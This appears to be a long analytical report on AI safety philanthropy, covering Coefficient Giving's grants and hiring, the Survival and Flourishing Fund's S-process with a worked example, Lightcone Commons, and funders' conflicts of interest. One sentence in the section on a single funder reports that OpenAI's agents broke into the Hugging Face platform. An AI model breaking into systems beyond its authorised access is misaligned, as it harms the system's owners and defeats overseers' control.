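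### What has it funded on AI and jobs?

Coefficient Giving's published work on employment is much smaller and consists mainly of research. An early example was the $120,000 workshop at Stanford. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* later listed the economics of AI among the fields Open Philanthropy wanted to help grow, alongside alignment, governance and information security. Epoch's new economics programmes will add to this, but Coefficient Giving did not announce a separate budget for them.

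The most relevant money is in a $10–30 million funding call that Coefficient Giving's global health staff opened in June 2026. Although the call is mainly about health, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* discusses work and incomes in poorer countries at length. Many countries have grown richer by exporting manufactured goods and services such as call centres and software. If AI takes over the services and factories move back to rich countries, poorer countries may no longer be able to grow this way. Their governments would then collect less tax from workers just as more people needed help.

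The call suggests projects of several sizes:

- For less than $100,000, researchers could map which occupations in poorer countries are most exposed to AI. Existing methods suit American jobs better than informal work.
- For $100,000 to $1 million, a think tank could track AI's effects on pay, hours and employment every quarter in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation.
- In the same price range, economists could study how governments might raise money when taxes on labour bring in less.
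- For more than $1 million, a small team could work inside a government to redesign cash payments for people whose jobs or hours AI has cut.

These are examples, and Coefficient Giving did not promise to fund anyone who proposed them. None is a retraining or job-matching programme. Even if the whole $30 million went to work on jobs, it would be about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. According to the call, this work is separate from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which deals with potential catastrophes, and covers sudden, large changes that would fall short of a catastrophe.

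The grants Coefficient Giving has published fit the complaint that it gives far more to reducing catastrophic risk than to helping workers, though its funds may have made grants on AI and jobs that they chose not to feature on their public pages.

### Why is it moving faster?

One reason is that the organisation's leaders think transformative AI may come sooner than they once expected. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking pointed to rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software and the fast-growing revenues of AI companies. Berger, who spent most of his career there on global health, admitted he had been sceptical of the AI work at first. He wrote in March that people who expected transformative AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

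Coefficient Giving also expects large sums from other donors, many of them newly rich from shares in AI companies. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use much more money. A grant now is therefore worth more to them than the same grant in two years, and those that grow early will be better able to use later donations. This argument is weaker if the new money never comes, because grantees that had expanded would then depend on Coefficient Giving to keep funding their larger organisations.

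Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. In its spring hiring notice, it advertised for at least ten people across its catastrophic risk teams and said that each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that if he hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

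A commenter who had done temporary grantmaking for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. He said the fund's temporary evaluators distribute millions after investigating for a month or two. If this works, he argued, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it does harm, the fund should stop.

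Muehlhauser replied that a good group can still be short of money for several reasons. It may want to find other donors, or its extra work may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or it may be waiting for staff to look at its case. He added that most of the new employees' time would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than choosing among applications.

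His answer supports only part of the claim about staff time. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews, but they would not help a group whose plans fall below the bar, which Coefficient Giving could change without hiring anyone. The staff shortage is also partly due to its choice to create organisations, when answering applications would move more money per employee.

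Coefficient Giving struggles to hire. It extended its May deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company instead.

### Do large, fast grants weaken scrutiny?

One investigator and one approver may miss problems that a slower process would catch, and the sums are large enough for a mistake to matter. Critics still fault Coefficient Giving for at least one grant, the $30 million for OpenAI. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that it looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and called for public reflection on what went wrong.

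Coefficient Giving defends its faster process by saying that it has moved decisions closer to the people who know most about each proposal. It cut steps especially where a grant was clearly good enough, and it says it will still reject many proposals, including good ones. Slow decisions also do harm if dangerous systems are only a few years away. No one can yet test this defence properly, because the largest grants are only a few months old. The OpenAI grant is poor evidence that speed causes mistakes, because Open Philanthropy made it long before the new process existed.

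As a further check, Coefficient Giving can hold back about a third of Resolution's grant under conditions that concern hiring and computing needs. These conditions would stop Resolution from receiving money it couldn't use, but they wouldn't show whether its research was any good.

Outside scrutiny has also become harder because the organisation publishes less about its decisions. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of new hires. Coefficient Giving said that such radical transparency "didn't scale well". Hoffman could criticise the OpenAI grant in detail because Open Philanthropy had published its reasons. Today's critics have much less to work with in a short announcement and a list of featured grants. Faster approval would be less worrying if Coefficient Giving still published as much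 as Open Philanthropy did in 2017.

Finding founders directly may narrow the range of people who get money, since staff are more likely to think of people they already know. Muehlhauser gave four examples of grantmakers who had joined his team early in their careers, as evidence that newcomers could do the job. Another commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. This is a reason to want open calls as well as headhunting, though it shows little about who receives grants. Project Tailwind may help, because anyone can respond to it.

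### What happens when one funder pays for most of a field?

Resolution starts with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hopes to raise larger sums from a mixture of donors once it has results, but until then it could close if Coefficient Giving changed its mind. Other grantees have a similar problem. Muehlhauser wrote that money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving, even for grantees who are trying to diversify.

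Fast growth makes such grantees harder to rescue if Coefficient Giving withdraws, because few existing donors could replace it. Redwood's new funding is at least $35 million a year, more than two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all of AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving's staff also encourage strong grantees to plan for higher salaries and bigger computing budgets, which are hard to cut later.

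Open Philanthropy's old worry that a dominant funder's opinions carry too much weight still applies. In his letter, Berger warned against becoming a "strategic funder" that believes it has all the answers and treats its grantees like subcontractors. He prefers to guard against this by funding any proposal that clears the bar, whether or not it fits the funder's own strategy. But Coefficient Giving's staff still judge what clears the bar, and their recent move towards designing organisations and recruiting founders gives them more influence over the field's direction.

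Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quoted a New York Times report that Moskovitz, one of the main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, and that his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public in November 2026. That summer, Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A sceptic could reasonably ask who paid the investigators, even if the money had no effect on the findings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz's wealth was heavily exposed to AI, so a crash in AI shares could hurt many grantees at once.

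Berger replies that somebody has to do this work now. He told the news site Semafor that governments move too slowly to build the necessary safeguards, and that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Philanthropy can pay for outside scrutiny until regulators are ready, and a field that depends on one donor is better than one that hardly exists. This is a good argument for making the grants, but it doesn't show that one donor should keep providing most of the money, and Coefficient Giving doesn't claim that it should.

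Coefficient Giving's remedy is to bring in more donors. The team that works with them grew from two people to ten in 2025, and it prepares lists of possible grants for donors who want to make their own decisions. By May 2026 Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. This should protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna lose money or change their minds. It protects them much less against errors of judgement by Coefficient Giving's staff, because a group the staff have rejected gains little from new donors who rely on their advice.

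## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund turn judgements into grants?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about a dozen evaluators with different views compete for shares of a donor's money, and software turns their opinions into dollar amounts. An applicant with one strong supporter can win a large grant even if the other evaluators see no value in funding it. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, one investigator and one approver usually decide a grant.

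### Whose money is it?

SFF has no endowment. It only recommends grants, and its donors then make them. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in its main rounds of 2024 and 2025. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software and runs the rounds.

Tallinn publishes his priorities to guide applicants and evaluators. He focuses on the dangers of advanced AI and favours restrictions on its development, such as certification of large data centres, limits on computing power and laws that make developers liable for harm. Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's software, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that most of Tallinn's money goes to aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI. The rest has gone to causes as varied as longevity research and legal rights for rivers. Evaluators may support projects outside his priorities, and sometimes do.

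The table totals the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds for each year, using its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results. The amounts cover all causes.

| Year | Estimate before the rounds | Amount distributed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
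| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |

The total is about $146 million. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that Lightspeed Grants organised and Tallinn asked SFF to include. In every year except 2021, the annual total reached or passed the top of SFF's estimated range, so SFF's forecasts have not reliably predicted how much Tallinn would give.

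### From application to grant

An applicant fills in one long form, which also requests a speculation grant. This is a quick payment approved by a "speculator", someone Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen for their judgement. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

The speculation grant is also the usual way into the round. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders (SFF's term for evaluators) can add an application without one, but rarely do.

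SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the amount later recommended in the round. If that amount is smaller, the applicant keeps the whole speculation grant. In 2025, for example, the Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000.

Recommenders read applications, write notes and question one another. For each applicant they assess, they draw a curve showing how much good another dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The curve normally falls, because the first $50,000 might keep a project running while the fifth $50,000 pays for something it could manage without.

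The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend. At each turn, a recommender gives money to the applicant where it would do the most good according to that recommender's own curves, counting what others have already given. The donor also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct more money. The recommenders and the donor can change their curves during the discussion.

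At the end, the donor, Tallinn, can adjust the software's recommended amounts. He can also make grants that the process didn't recommend.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Each directs $150,000 in steps of $50,000. The applicants are a research lab, a training course and a policy group. The recommenders score the value of each successive $50,000 as follows:

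| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: lab | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana: course | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana: policy group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lab | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: course | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben: policy group | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Ana goes first and the two alternate:

1. Ana gives $50,000 to the lab (10 points).
2. Ben gives $50,000 to the policy group (9).
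3. Ana gives the lab its second $50,000 (8).
4. Ben gives the policy group its second $50,000 (7).
5. Ana's score for the lab has now fallen to 5, so she gives $50,000 to the course (7).
6. Ben gives the policy group its third $50,000 (6).

The lab gets $100,000, the course $50,000 and the policy group $150,000. The policy group receives the most money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the donor had averaged the two sets of scores and spent the $300,000 on the highest averages, the policy group would have received $50,000.

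The donor could limit Ben's influence by trusting him less. If Ana directed $200,000 and Ben $100,000, each applicant would get $100,000.

Ana could also get more of what she wants by being dishonest. Suppose she gives the lab only 5 points for every $50,000. She then spends her first two turns on the course. Ben funds the policy group first, but on his next turn he sees that nobody has funded the lab and gives it $50,000. Ana adds the lab's second $50,000 at the end. The lab still gets $100,000, but the course gets $50,000 more and the policy group $50,000 less.

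Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, acknowledged in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the method somewhat. He thought it would be obvious if they did, and that SFF was unusually good at shutting out those who tried. This protection depends on recommenders reading one another's notes closely enough to notice when a score doesn't match what its author believes.

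### The 2025 round

In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million to 89 recipients, an average of about $386,000. About 86% of the money was for recipients working mainly on AI, and a little over 7% was for those working mainly on biosecurity. The AI share, roughly $29 million, was about a twelfth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

The largest recommendation was $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI might develop. The AI Policy Institute and MIRI each got about $1.6 million, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million.

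Six recommenders worked on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated power and individual liberty, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with spreading AI's benefits and helping people with little power. The software also created an artificial thirteenth recommender by averaging everyone's curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the money divided like this:

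| Recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all recommenders | No separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The Freedom Track recommenders directed nearly eight times as much money as the Fairness Track recommenders. This may be because Tallinn trusted the Freedom Track recommenders' choices more, or because the Fairness Track recommenders saw fewer good uses for large sums, but the published figures don't show which.

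Many recipients got nearly all their money from one track. The Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and the Main Track supplied all but $77,000 of SecureDNA's $1.5 million. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got a $667,000 recommendation even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The company would probably have got nothing if the system had required general agreement.

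About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Each applicant chose how much Tallinn would add to every outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3, so it had to raise $90,000 to collect $270,000.

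SFF created the pledges to make its recipients less dependent on any one funder, and the software favoured applicants who accepted them. The pledges only bring new money into the field if the outside donors wouldn't have given it to similar work anyway. Because of the conditions, the $34.33 million is an upper limit on what the recommendations would pay out.

### Did any of the money help workers?

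No recipient's name or stated purpose in the 2025 list mentions jobs, wages or worker power. The largest sums from the Fairness Track went to AI governance, democracy and responsible AI research, including $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation.

The recommendation most closely related to worker power was $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports people inside AI companies who want to report dangers. None of that money came from the Fairness Track, and OAISIS works on AI safety rather than the livelihoods of people whom AI replaces.

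Nearly all the recommendations were for general support, so a policy institute could have spent some of its grant on studying employment. But SFF didn't ask for such work in its 2026 Fairness Track either. The track's stated aims were to give poorer countries more say over AI, resist monopolies, prevent unfair discrimination, and widen access to AI and its benefits. A project on displaced workers could fit the last aim, but SFF didn't suggest one.

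### Plans for 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including $14–28 million through its main round and that round's three tracks. It expected to announce the main round's results in September and pay recipients before the end of the year.

The remaining $6–12 million was for three new themes: climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each had its own recommenders and $2–4 million. SFF hoped to reach causes that its earlier rounds had rarely supported, and expected to announce the results for these themes by the end of November.

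Under its self-enhancement theme, SFF argued that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically". Technology that made people smarter might eventually help them compete with machines for work, but it would not help someone who loses a job in the next few years.

### Is the method worth the effort?

The main advantage of SFF's method is that a donor can draw on many people's knowledge without handing the decision to any of them. If a conventional foundation's staff agree on a mistaken view, the donor may never hear a serious alternative. An SFF donor sees where people disagree and can fund more than one side. Unusual projects also have a chance, because a single enthusiast can secure money for them, but a bad project can get money just as easily.

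SFF publishes more about each grant than Coefficient Giving now does. It discloses how much each track supported a recipient and whether a recommender publicly objected, but usually not anyone's reasons.

The main burden on recommenders is time. One of the 2026 recommenders complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the work took far more than the promised 30 hours. SFF asked recommenders to give 150 to 200 applications a first score in one hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. This recommender read none of the applications in full, partly because they were so long, and found that other recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

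Recommenders also had trouble with the curves. One experienced recommender first drew curves showing that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, then changed them after a colleague objected. Few recommenders seemed to understand how to value matching pledges. If recommenders can't express their opinions properly in the software, its results will look precise but contain their mistakes.

Applicants wait about five months after the deadline for a decision, and the main round runs only once a year. The critic also thought recommenders paid too little attention to what other funders would do. For example, if Tallinn gives $1 million to a group whose budget Good Ventures would otherwise have filled, he mostly saves Good Ventures $1 million.

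The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp replied that recommenders had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. Applications had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 alone, which meant that many applicants didn't have to wait for the main decision. He also argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would take attention from the good ones.

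His point about speculation grants answers much of the complaint about slowness, at least for groups that can start with a small sum. The point about the form is weaker, because a long form also deters good applicants who are busy. One reader used to American government health research grants, whose applications can run to more than 100 pages, found SFF's application much easier.

Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms but still had a positive view of SFF. He too had spent more than 30 hours on each round, sometimes several times more, and wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Even the critic thought that SFF probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Both were insiders who had agreed to take part, and an applicant who gave up halfway through the form might judge SFF more harshly.

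#### Conflicts of interest

People who know the AI safety field well enough to judge applicants often work in it. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI, which received one of the round's largest recommendations. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, so there is no sign in the figures that they directed much to their own organisation. But recommenders discuss applicants across tracks, and three of the twelve were anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully check for conflicts of interest.

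Changing the recommenders each round limits how much power any one person can build up, but it also means that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The turnover is only partial. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) publicly names three recommenders on the 2024 Freedom and Fairness Tracks, and all three returned in 2025.

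### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that adapts the S-process for many donors and aims to run a round every three months. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the discussion site LessWrong and was one of SFF's larger recipients in 2025, with a recommendation of $1.3 million.

When several donors like the same project, each would prefer the others to pay for it, because that leaves more money for projects the others don't support. The Lightcone Commons platform tries to solve this problem by splitting the cost between those donors in proportion to their total giving in the round. If one donor is giving $8 million and another $2 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000, they pay $80,000 and $20,000.

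Habryka removed several features that SFF's recommenders had complained about. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and applicants don't need a speculation grant to get equal consideration. Matching pledges get no special treatment. The form has four required sections and, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applying takes a few minutes. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, much as SFF does with speculators.

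Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors send through them, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directed $5 million would earn $100,000. The evaluators' fee could attract better evaluators and pay for more careful work than SFF's 30 hours allow. It also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear, since their income depends on donors' trust.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, another fund for AI safety. By mid-November 2026 the platform had decided its first grants. Four rounds a year of the expected size would distribute $60–100 million, far more than SFF distributed in 2025. Much of that might not be additional money for AI safety, because two of the platform's biggest donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, already give through SFF and Coefficient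 Giving.

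## Who else pays for AI safety, and how much of that wealth comes from AI companies?

Other philanthropic funders gave AI safety roughly $120 million in 2025. Estimates of what they will give in 2026 add up to about $730 million, but $600 million of that comes from rough guesses about two funders, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. Most AI safety money so far has come from people who made their fortunes at older technology companies such as Facebook and Skype. A growing part now comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the field studies.

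### The other funders

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | Half-year count, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Guess, based on $130 million of grants in preparation |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's own plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess |
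| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $10 million | No estimate | |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Half-year count, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | The funder's own plan |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million (guess) | Closing | |

Longview advises rich donors and runs its own funds. A staff member reported the 2025 figure, which was more than double the 2024 figure. For 2026 there is only a running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year, assuming the second half matches the first. However, one very large gift could account for much of the rise, and if Longview's donors gave nothing after June, the year's total would be $177 million.

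Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that makes both grants and for-profit investments. Its AI grants fund work on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. The $100 million figure comes from a job advertisement and may include gifts to animal welfare and other causes.

Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, divided its $10 million among 27 academic projects. Its wider AI programme focuses more on useful applications and faster progress than on safety. AISTOF, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, has raised $30 million over three years. It hasn't said how much it has paid out, so the $10 million figure for AISTOF is a third of what it has raised.

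Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Some of AISTOF's grants pass through Manifund, so a little money appears twice in the table. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety careers, had given away about $400,000 when it announced plans to increase that tenfold.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Effective Altruism Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff and starts with about $1 million. The new fund will mostly make grants of less than $150,000 to new projects and will publish a report every quarter. It needs to raise much more even to match the old fund's average of about $4 million a year.

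AI companies also give to outside safety researchers, usually through pooled funds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI said £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. The project's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives its size as just over $10 million. These gifts are small compared with what the companies' shareholders may give.

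### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under it. In October 2025 it finished reorganising the two. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received shares in it. Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

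At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $220 billion in May 2026.

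Most of this wealth is in shares, which the foundation must sell or borrow against before it can give much away. Even so, its first grants drew criticism. The head of the James Irvine Foundation, which supports low-paid workers in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they were "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

OpenAI's nonprofit is called a foundation, but it has no minimum payout because it is not legally a private foundation. For 2024 it filed the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form for charities that are not private foundations. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Beaty reported from the same year's filings that the nonprofit received just $4,433 in contributions, so its ability to give depends almost entirely on OpenAI's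 value.

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience". Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* does not give the amount for each area, though the economic programme later received an initial $250 million. The $1 billion includes the first spending from the foundation's earlier $25 billion pledge, so adding the two would count some money twice.

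In September 2026, OpenAI the company, separately from the foundation's grants, committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The help includes AI tools and technical support, so part of the value may be access to OpenAI's own products.

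### What has it given for model safety?

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under it, according to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers four areas:

- Model safety includes research on alignment, independent institutions that evaluate models, and ways to check that companies deploy them safely.
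- Biosecurity covers the prevention and detection of outbreaks, along with protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments.
- Cybersecurity money is mainly for important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves against AI-assisted attacks.
- Work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects their development and relationships.

Only model safety clearly counts as AI safety research under the counting rules. Some of the biosecurity and cybersecurity work may prevent catastrophes that AI helps to cause, but measures such as better air filters don't make AI systems themselves safer. The definition used here also excludes research on children and chatbots, as well as the $2 million that OpenAI, the company, announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*.

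Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive, and at the start of October the OpenAI Foundation still listed his June essay as the programme's latest news. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, but nothing suggests that the foundation split the money evenly. The $250 million in the table is even less certain, because it is an extrapolation from all four areas.

The OpenAI Foundation also influences safety through its control of the company, which may matter more than its grants. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy, to its board and to that committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

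### How company shares become charity

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff wrote that the company's scheme for matching employees' donations is the most generous in the history of the technology industry. The founders' pledge will add to AI safety funding only if they choose recipients in the field.

Many shareholders give through a donor-advised fund, an account held by a public charity. The donor transfers shares to the charity and usually gets a tax deduction straight away. The charity can then sell the shares without paying capital gains tax. The donor recommends who should receive the money but can't take it back. US law sets no deadline for these recommendations, so the money can stay in the account for years.

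Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. A stock market listing makes selling much easier, but existing shareholders normally accept a lock-up, a period of up to about six months in which they can't sell. If they donate shares to a charity during the lock-up, the charity usually has to accept the same restriction.

Suppose an employee puts $1 million of shares into a donor-advised fund just before a listing, and the company adds another $1 million in matching shares. If the price halves before the lock-up ends, the fund can raise only $1 million for charities by selling them.

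Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its founders can give away the shares they have promised and still keep their majority on most shareholder votes, according to Fortune's October report on the filing. In September OpenAI also expected to list before the end of the year. In early December, however, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

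### Where the $40 billion comes from

Berger told Semafor that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American giving. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) traced the figure to Ransohoff's estimate that the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, so $37 billion would be about 6% of that.

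Berger said this calculation depends on both companies listing successfully, their shares keeping their value, and the donors spending unusually fast. The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Rich donors have typically given away only 1–1.5% of their wealth a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion between Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich.

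| Value of the shares | Giving at 10% a year | Giving at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | $37 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $185 billion, if prices halve | $18.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

In this table, how fast the donors give matters more than the share price. If their shares kept their full value and they gave at the usual pace, they would give less than a third of what they would give at a 10% rate after share prices had halved.

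The OpenAI Foundation matters most here because its stake would be about 60% of Ransohoff's total. Spending 10% of that $220 billion stake would mean giving $22 billion a year, but the foundation has promised at least $1 billion for its first year, about a twentieth as much. For now, the $40 billion depends heavily on a donor that plans to spend far more slowly than assumed, though the foundation is new and may speed up a great deal.

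A crash could also reduce the percentage of their wealth that donors are willing to give, as when Open Philanthropy paused new grants in 2022. Shares already in donor-advised funds would still be set aside for charity, but they would be worth less.

Some funders are already spending more because they expect this money. In 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. It called the increase a one-off and said the main reason was its growing expectation of future gifts from Good Ventures and other donors.

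No one knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety. People who get rich from AI may prefer other causes, such as farm animal welfare or curing diseases. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations to campaigns against factory farming, and donors claimed all of it in under two days. Fortune reported that Patel and Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on farm animal welfare, began organising dinners at OpenAI and other AI companies to discuss the cause with employees.

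### Can AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny?

Several existing funders of AI safety were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies their grantees study. Tallinn (SFF) led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving), Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Sciences) and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. It is unclear how much of their giving comes from those shares, because most of these donors were already rich and some may have sold since.

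TNW argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI systems is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Part of this worry is that a fall in AI shares could reduce funding for that scrutiny just when the companies were cutting their own safety budgets. That would be a problem even if no donor tried to influence researchers.

The other part is bias, since criticising Anthropic may reduce the wealth of a group's potential funders, while criticising OpenAI may help them. Any bias from Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic would have favoured harsh findings in Redwood's investigation of OpenAI. A harder test of independence would be for a group to publish a damaging investigation of Anthropic while hoping for grants from its founders.

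Personal ties add to the concern. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were close to Open Philanthropy's leadership when it funded OpenAI in 2017, later co-founded Anthropic. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and said there was an impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation".

Berger rejected that label. He said that Coefficient Giving didn't have the same personal stakes as the companies, and that it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his senior colleagues. That may be true of his staff, but Moskovitz still has a stake. Berger also noted that Anthropic's potential donors are many separate individuals. No one of them could easily dictate terms, though they all hold shares in the same company.

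He is more persuasive about the alternatives. He argued that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropists can support experts whom regulators might later hire. Groups that refused all money connected with AI would have few large donors left, and being paid directly by the companies they investigate would create a more obvious conflict of interest.

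Tallinn's record is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that investing in an AI company always makes a donor protect it. He favours legal restrictions on AI that could reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, and SFF has recommended grants of his money to MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. But Tallinn had worried about AI for years before he invested, and people who earned their shares by building the technology may feel differently.

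The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict. It wants to fund independent tests of AI models, and it controls and partly owns a company that makes such models. Taylor chairs the foundation's board and announced the 2025 reorganisation as chair of OpenAI's board. A tester with a foundation grant might reasonably worry that it wouldn't be renewed after a damaging report on OpenAI. The foundation could reduce this problem by paying testers for several years in advance or letting an outside body choose them.

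The Alignment Project already works somewhat like that. Experts review proposals, and the project pools money from companies, governments and charities. OpenAI gave the existing coalition and review process as reasons for donating through it. A researcher with one of these grants depends less on any single company, although OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

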